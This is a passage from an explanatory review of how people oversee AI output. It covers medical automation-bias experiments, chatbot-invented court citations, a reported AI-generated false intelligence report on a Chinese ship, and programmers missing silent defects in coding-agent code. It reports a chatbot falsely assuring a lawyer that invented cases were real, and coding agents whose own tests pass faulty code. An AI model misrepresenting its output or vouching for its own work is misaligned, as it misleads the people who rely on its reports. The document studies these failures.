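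| Clicking, waiting or answering first | 48% | 26% | 27% |
| No AI | – | – | 49% |

Forcing therefore recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points that participants lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. It did not significantly change accuracy across all questions. On the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, it did not significantly reduce overreliance (26% compared with 30%). The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

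Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether answering first helped people with medical training, and it did not. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal while looking at a visual display of each recording. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in its developers' validation, but in the experiment it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken down.

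Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened to each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and change their own. Overall accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right, while those who answered first got 52%. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so the two groups agreed with it on 35% and 48% of the recordings, respectively.

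The AI was wrong on 20 of the 40 recordings, but only six participants reported afterwards that they had noticed its reliability declining. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported noticing the decline.

The 13-point gap between the groups is uncertain because scores varied widely, and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 27 points. Schlicker and colleagues did find a statistically significant difference between the groups in how accuracy changed across the four blocks. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that answering first gave no protection here, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

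The participants who answered first often had the right answer and gave it up. Their initial accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, and from the second block on, participants' accuracy with the AI was lower than that. But their confidence in their initial answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led them to question their own judgement when the AI disagreed with them. This would have been especially damaging in the last block, where the AI disagreed with them whenever they were right and only then.

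### Why forcing helped with meals but not heart sounds

The most likely reason the results differ is that the AI's errors were easier to confirm in the meal experiment. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already picked the rice could see that it was on the plate but missing from the list. A participant who hears a murmur and then reads "normal" can only listen again, and participants rated their own skill at this as 3 out of 5 on average. Answering first gives a person an opinion to compare with the AI's, but it does not show which is right. The Milan mammogram experiment, where a reader's second look is also a matter of judgement, similarly found almost no benefit from judging first.

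The meal study also had more overreliance for forcing to reduce. People who saw the suggestions right away followed 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 35% in the last block of the heart-sound study. The reduction to 48% is an average over three forcing designs. Schlicker and colleagues tested only one of them, with 24 people in each group. Neither study varied how easy the errors were to confirm, so that explanation remains untested.

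A first answer could be useful to the hospital even if it does not help the physician who gives it. Suppose physicians working alone classify 75% of heart sounds correctly, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. Their first answers will disagree with the AI on 30% of recordings when it is 90% accurate, on 45% if its accuracy falls to 60%, and on 75% if its accuracy falls to zero. A program that pools first answers from many physicians could detect this rise in disagreement before any one physician did. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice a malfunction, though they mean tools that track shifts in the mix of patients and diagnoses.

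### Reminders and displayed confidence

Qazi's team designed a second trial around a lighter intervention, which keeps the advice visible and adds information about how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, again describes six cases. The advice this time comes from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of the cases. One group sees the advice as plain text. When the other group opens the advice, they also see ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a coloured signal for that recommendation.

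Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The average of these ratings, not the recommending model's own probabilities, determines the signal's colour. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical datasets, orange if it is above that accuracy but below 100%, and green if all three models are completely confident. If ChatGPT's accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red signal, while ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% would produce an orange one.

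The colours are useful only if red advice is wrong more often than orange or green advice. This may be easier to achieve in the study than in a clinic, because the researchers alter the advice on purpose, so the three models are rating errors that none of them made. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating the mistakes of ChatGPT-5.1, and it may well rate an error as plausible for the same reason it produced it. The other two models might miss some of the same errors.

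The signals' effect on cases with correct advice matters as much as their effect on cases with wrong advice. Suppose they raise scores by 10 points when the advice is wrong but lower them by 4 points when it is right, because physicians become warier of all advice. The average score would rise by 3 points in a trial where half the advice is wrong, but fall by 2.6 points in a clinic where a tenth of it is wrong. Trials should therefore report the two kinds of case separately, because a combined score would hide the opposing effects.

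The second trial compares giving both cues with giving neither, so it cannot show which cue causes any effect. The two cues could even have opposite effects. Qazi's team intends the accuracy figure as a reminder that the model is fallible, but in the heart-sound study, a figure of 96% may have led people to distrust their own judgment.

Earlier evidence on displaying confidence is not encouraging. In one version of the meal experiment, a message gave the AI's confidence in its suggestion whenever that confidence was low. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this version and the one that showed only an explanation.

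### Explanations that persuade

An explanation might help a physician who cannot tell from a confidence figure whether to believe an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found that the studies it covered had not tested this directly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing it in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Their study, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, included 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians.

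The members of the public looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI's answer, which was right on ten of them and wrong on two. Some people saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it. Others saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures.

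| Shown with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. The AI was right five times out of six, so people who read them gained the most on average, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those who saw only the confidence. On these figures, a written explanation leads to better results than showing only the confidence as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation counts all errors equally, but a missed melanoma can be fatal, while mistaking a harmless mole for one leads to an unnecessary appointment. The overall differences between the four kinds of display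 were not statistically significant.

An image classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for whatever the classifier had concluded. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations seldom invented signs, but often relied on ambiguous ones that were only partly present. A reader who treats such an explanation as further evidence for the diagnosis is counting the classifier's answer twice, because GPT-4V would have argued for the opposite conclusion if the classifier had reached it.

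Readers were also poor at judging the quality of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each one for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, poor written explanations still improved people's accuracy more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen similar images did. Tone may explain some of this, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged it to sound confident. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to present the same reasons in both confident and hesitant wording.

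### Whether physicians resist

The physicians had the harder task of typing their top three diagnoses for each photograph, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. An AI that was right on about 79% of the images raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls this expertise a firewall.

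The accuracy figures cannot support so strong a conclusion. The physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so their score could not fall far, whereas the members of the public started at about 70%. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled without any change in the score. Measuring how often this happened would require counting the physicians who adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

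To allow for the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues also gave it to 320 medical students, who appeared to defer to the AI more than the physicians did. The researchers classed participants as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. But each participant saw only two or three images with wrong advice. A physician who ignored the AI and was right on 11.5% of such images would have about a three-in-four chance of getting them all wrong, and so risk being counted as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects skill rather than deference. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

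The study also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, although participants who saw the AI's answer first could not see it when they gave their final answer. Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, because the share of deferential participants tended to be higher when the AI's answer came first. Among the public, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, for those who saw written explanations. This amounts to three or four people, since the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation. There may be good reasons to have physicians answer first, such as keeping their skills in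 practice, but these results provide little support for it.

Other studies have found that explanations help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Thirty-four improved and 20 did worse. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press article, describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice from GPT-4 with its errors left in. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning performed better than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, or a list of five possibilities. A radiologist can check each step against the scan and may find the one that is wrong, while someone without that training can judge only the text. But these averages combine right and wrong advice, so explanations could have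 improved them and still made some of the errors more persuasive.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

Physicians who accept a wrong answer might discover the error when they see how their patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were uninformative, because both groups responded identically.

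In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct rating of its effectiveness was therefore 50 out of 100 for both kinds of patient. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
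|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

After treating all 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5, where 3 was neutral. The second experiment did not include this rating. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more, which fits the Berlin finding that trust ratings are a poor indicator of how people check an AI's output.

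The physicians' own treatment decisions had made the AI look right. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. The difference arose only because physicians gave the drug to more of the first group. To notice this, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups while keeping a mental tally of four recovery rates.

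Even with a perfect tally, an individual physician could not have been sure whether to trust the AI. With about 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other, chance could easily produce a gap of 25 percentage points between the two groups' recovery rates. A physician who began with some trust in the AI could reasonably have kept part of it. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the system in an area they knew nothing about, particularly as nobody had told them it was experimental.

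The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. The average physician in the second experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and any difference in recovery rates between the two groups was due to chance. That is usually enough evidence to rule out a large benefit, yet the physicians rated the drug well above zero for both kinds of patient. The AI's advice may not fully explain these ratings, since people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway.

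Vinas and colleagues had no group that saw the same labels from a human source, so the objection to Qazi's trial applies here too. In their earlier experiments, though, anonymous internet users did the same task with labels that the researchers had not presented as the work of an AI, and they made the same mistakes.

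## Fabricated court citations and a false military intelligence report

When a physician in Qazi's trial accepted a wrong diagnosis, the error affected only the answer sheet. In a court or an army, other people act on the finished document, usually without seeing what went into it. Lawyers and litigants have cited cases that chatbots invented, and a few of those cases have appeared in judges' orders. In spring 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report about its cargo. Enough is public about both failures to trace the error through each handoff.

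### From one brief to thousands

The best-known early example is Mata v. Avianca, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. One lawyer got them from ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief without looking them up. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. When the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 that June.

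Other lawyers repeated the mistake despite the publicity, which the programmer Simon Willison had assumed would deter them, as he recalled in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases involving invented material, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is especially strong for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

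Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. If one fake in five leads to a decision that Charlotin finds, his 2,334 cases imply about 11,700 in all. If it is one in twenty, they imply about 46,700. Nobody knows the true share, or how many people used a chatbot for a filing and got every citation right, so incidents like these show how an error can happen but can't be used to calculate an error rate.

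The trend is also hard to interpret. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though some recent decisions have probably not reached him yet. Charlotin credits most of the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right about the decline, but judges who have seen several fake citations may also have stopped writing about them.

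Other counts use different rules. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, as Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) explains.

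Even a single case can be difficult to classify. In State v. Smith, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations had come from. Axis Intelligence's AI incident tracker still listed generative AI as the system involved, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The entry accurately reported her denial, but anyone who counts incidents only by the system listed will miss it. The court referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

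### Why lawyers skipped a cheap lookup

A lawyer can check whether a case exists by typing its volume and page number into a legal database. This takes a minute or two, and if the case is invented, the lawyer finds nothing or a different case. Few of the checks in earlier sections were as quick or as conclusive. A radiologist, for example, may still be unsure after looking at a shadow again.

People skip the lookup partly because a citation looks as if someone has already done it. It gives the names of the parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. Before chatbots, hardly anyone would have made all of that up, so a complete citation was good evidence that its author had opened the case. The lawyer who used ChatGPT in Mata told the court that he had not imagined it could fabricate cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and was in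 the main legal databases. This reply did not verify the case because it came from the same model as the citation.

His firm's research subscription also gave him only limited access to federal cases, so the lookup would have taken him more than a minute or two. People who represent themselves often have no paid subscription. They accounted for most of the US cases in Charlotin's database in October 2025, according to Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes. Free databases exist, but someone without legal training may not know about them, or that a chatbot can invent a case.

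Others may not realise that they have used a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Lawyers have long used search engines to find sources, and when an AI-written answer appears above the links, someone in a hurry can easily mistake it for a source.

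Lawyers may also have little incentive to check citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes three minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $300. If the lawyer considers only a fine of $5,000, as in Mata, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a fine is above 6%. A lawyer who thinks of ChatGPT as a search engine will put that chance near zero. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the client, who may lose the case, and to the opponent and judge, who spend hours looking for decisions that don't exist.

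But weak incentives can't be the whole explanation, since lawyers have failed to check citations even when a great deal was at stake. In a £16 million High Court dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge, as the Guardian reported and Bot Mutiny summarised. A lawyer who is wrong about where a citation came from may see no reason to check it, even when the stakes are high.

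### Opposing counsel as a checker

In Mata, the researcher's colleague, who signed the brief, and the airline's lawyers could both have checked the citations before the judge did. The colleague knew the researcher, relied on him and wanted the argument to succeed. The airline's lawyers, whose client was paying them to look for weaknesses in the argument, caught the fake cases about two weeks after the filing.

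Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone, but both crew members were on the same side and looked at the same aid. Opposing counsel searches the law separately and benefits from finding a mistake, so their errors should be less correlated with those of the lawyer who wrote the brief, unless both sides use the same chatbot and trust its answers.

Courts can give opponents more reason to check citations by making the side at fault pay for the check. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after finding "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The judge also ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. Opponents still have to pay for the check first, without knowing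 whether they will get the money back.

This arrangement can miss errors. An opponent has little reason to check a citation for a point that nobody disputes, even if the judge later repeats it. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may not check at all, and when both sides represent themselves, the court has to do the checking. Looking up a citation also catches only invented cases. If a chatbot cites a real case but misstates what the court decided, someone has to read the decision to notice, which may take twenty minutes instead of two. As better models invent fewer cases, misstatements of real ones may make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

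### Fake cases in judges' orders

In Shahid v. Esaam, a Georgia woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of it by publication. The court refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, as busy trial courts often ask the winning side to do.

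The judge could have looked up both cases in a few minutes. But a busy judge who receives a lawyer's draft may assume that the lawyer has checked it and that the other side will object to any errors. Once the judge signed the order, the invented cases carried the court's authority instead of one party's.

The wife had the strongest reason to check the cases because the order went against her. She appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. The husband's lawyer did not answer the accusation, and 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's own appeal brief were also fictitious. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI but could not be certain.

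By then, the wife had had to appeal because the judge had not made a check that would have taken minutes. If she had been unable to afford an appeal, the order would probably have stood, and Charlotin could not have counted the case.

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and attributed invented quotations to them. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law. The losing side spotted the errors within weeks in New Jersey and within days in Mississippi.

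The judges explained in letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October that a law school intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Both judges wrote that the office had released an early draft before the usual review. If so, the review might have caught the errors, but nothing stopped a draft from bypassing it. In the Georgia case, by contrast, the judge signed the order, and may have reviewed it, but the fake cases remained.

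An official opinion can also start a new chain of handoffs. Before Neals withdrew his opinion, shareholders suing a different company had cited it to support their case. A judge who looked up their citation would have found a real opinion. The judge would have had to open the cases Neals cited to find the errors.

### The report on the Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN published an account of an intelligence failure during the war with Iran that spring. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) drew on four anonymous sources. According to them, as Schuler retold it in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) and ynet in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), events went like this:

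1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached a wrong conclusion about the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. It said that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
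4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were in the air.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials took a closer look, discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

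The US government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later told the Daily Beast that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, as Ornedo reported in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026). Europa Press reported in *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) that the department also said it was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, and that China had not commented.

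Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the government to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), their letter cites public reports and refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination, so it adds no independent evidence. Unless an investigation publishes its findings, the account rests on CNN's four sources.

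### Who could have checked the cargo

The analyst was in the best position to check the chatbot's answer, with access to at least some of the intelligence it was given. Comparing the answer with the manifest might have taken minutes if the manifest described the cargo plainly, or much longer if the conclusion depended on piecing together intercepts. The analyst would have had a professional reason to get it right, but in wartime also a reason to be quick.

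None of the sources described what the analyst looked at. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) considers the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias, and it may be. But the analyst could also have opened the evidence and misread it, as some of the Berlin students did, or weighed it and sided with the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

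Writing the report was another chance to catch the error, because an analyst who has to choose evidence for each claim may notice when there isn't any. An analyst who hands that work to AI loses this chance. The published accounts do not mention a supervisor who approved the report before it circulated. CNN's sources said that different parts of the military use different tools and that there is no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

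The report's recipients had the most to lose from acting on a false claim, but some may not have had access to the signals intelligence or known that a chatbot had interpreted it. Social loafing may also have played a part, since each recipient could assume that the issuing command or one of the many other readers had checked the report.

Officials caught the error only at the last check. Schuler writes that they examined the underlying intelligence, while ynet writes that they scrutinised the report. They must have looked beyond the report's text at some point, since rereading a false statement about cargo would not have shown them that it was false. Checking had also become far more urgent by then, because an error could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers.

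Nobody has said publicly what prompted the officials to look. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that a Special Operations Command analyst discovered the report's AI origin, whereas the other accounts credit officials and mention the analyst only as the person who used the chatbot. Keating notes that CNN's report does not explain how the error was found. If the military always re-examines the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, then the safeguard worked, though dangerously late, but if the error was found only because one official happened to have doubts, the next false report may go undetected.

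AI's role is disputed in a deadlier case, the US bombing of an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. Keating says the bombing killed more than 150 people, mostly children, and thinks the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, a command-and-control system made by Palantir. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

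### What an institution adds to an error

Most people know that a chatbot's answer can be wrong, but the same answer is harder to question once it appears in a court order or an intelligence report, even though nobody has added any evidence for it.

Part of the reason is that the analyst's report was, according to ynet, the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. That habit made sense when a standard report took a trained person hours to write, because the format was a sign that someone had spent time with the evidence. AI can now produce the same format in seconds, so the format is now weak evidence of the work behind a report. Experiments with chains of language models also suggest that errors become harder to detect as models rewrite them.

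A large firm's name also gives a document authority. The consulting firm KPMG published a report on business uses of AI whose case studies contained numerous AI-generated errors and false claims. It withdrew the report after GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, exposed them (*Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, 2026). Readers had reason to think that a large firm would check its own examples. GPTZero had a commercial interest in finding errors, much as opposing counsel has an interest in finding them in a court filing.

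Sometimes a text carries the name of someone who did not write it. According to the Guardian's report in Bot Mutiny, a police officer in an English assault case gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim personal statement that would achieve the highest sentence. Courts treat such a statement as the victim's own account of the harm they suffered. If Copilot had added or exaggerated something, the judge could not have detected it without comparing the statement with the interviews.

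Distance from the evidence is the most damaging factor, because each handoff makes a claim harder to check. A lawyer who gets a citation from a chatbot only has to look it up. A judge who later finds the claim it was cited for in another court's opinion has to trace it through that opinion to the missing case. If two opinions repeat the claim, it may seem to have two independent sources when both rely on the same invented citation.

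Judge Wingate wrote in his letter to Grassley that drafts in his office must now have a copy of every cited case attached and go through a second independent review. Attaching the cases requires someone to look up each one, which exposes citations to cases that don't exist. It also lets the next reader check in a few minutes whether a real case supports the point.

An intelligence report cannot always include its sources, because many readers are not allowed to see them. Someone with access would have to check each important claim against the original material before the report circulates. The report could then mark which claims came from a chatbot and which of those the reviewer had checked, so that an officer planning to board a ship would know what still needed checking.

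## Programmers supervising coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs until it reports a task finished. The programmer supervising it can usually check the evidence behind that report, which the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship may not have been able to do. The programmer can read the code and try it on any input within seconds. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with this kind of access notice faults without being alerted to them, and found that they missed about three in five.

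### The silent-defect experiment

The 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each had an agent write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, another had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, and the third had an obvious fault, explained in a comment, that made the checks fail. Participants could edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they could not move on until the checks passed. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

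Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between rounds they saw the results of their first three solutions, and one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. The first round is therefore probably closer to how people check when they have no particular reason to be suspicious.

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but give no count. They also don't report how often participants flagged correct code as defective, so it is unclear whether the people who caught more silent defects were better at telling good code from bad or just more suspicious of all code.

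One task was to calculate how much each club member owed. Approved charges added to the total, refunds reduced it, and cancelled charges did not affect it. The faulty code ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. The table shows three tests a participant might have run, with invented amounts.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
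| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The first test is generic, the second checks one of the stated requirements, and both pass. Only a test with a refund reveals the fault, though a participant could also have found it by reading the code.

Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, the best result for any task. Only one of 12 fixed the defect in a function that merged overlapping class times. That code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. Because success varied so much between tasks, the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

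### Feeling vigilant and finding the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did, and whether they found and fixed the fault. Participants often felt sure of their work and took steps to check it, but those steps produced no evidence that could have revealed the fault.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat better. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. But people who rated themselves more thorough than others did had not necessarily checked more.

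Nearly everyone did some checking, as this breakdown of the 71 silent-defect tasks shows.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
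| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect another way | 2 |

A reminder to check the code would have been new information in only six of these tasks. In the 23 tasks with generic checks, participants needed a better idea of what to test. The five participants who produced the evidence but did not recognise it resemble the Berlin students who opened the right readings but did not take them in.

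Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, but the gaze data did not reliably distinguish success from failure. Overall, their eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they caught a defect (147 compared with 167), but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed one. Heart and breathing measurements did not help either. Time was a clearer sign. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They also spent more of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%).

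Skill in Python predicted success, with beginners resolving 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill, but the result makes sense because someone can know how to delegate to an agent without knowing that a refund needs its own test.

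A visible failure may have briefly made people more careful. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this effect had only faded, the second rate should have been about four in ten, as it was when the silent defect came before the visible failure. It was far lower and came from just six people, so chance probably exaggerated the contrast.

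### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

One participant said afterwards that they had assumed the solution was correct because the checks passed. A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so passing every test shows only that the code worked on those inputs. People can easily conclude that it works in general. Someone who stops looking for problems because no test failed is making an omission error.

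The risk grows when the same agent writes the code and the tests. Suppose it misunderstands refunds in the billing task. It writes code that ignores them, then a test that expects a total of $50 after a $50 charge and a $50 refund. The test passes because both contain the same mistake. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code.

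Tests written from faulty code seldom expose the fault. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models generated this way failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected version. Better instructions help, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests still caught at most about 30% of faults in model-written code, even when the researchers supplied inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour.

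Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, measured how well coding agents' own tests predict whether their code works. At the Chinese company Tencent, they had ten agents build 73 software features in stages, each on top of the agent's earlier code, and checked every stage with tests that the agents could not see. The new code passed these hidden tests 52.7% of the time when the agent's last test of its own had passed, and 45.2% of the time when that test had failed. After a stage that had gone wrong, only 24.5% of stages with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests.

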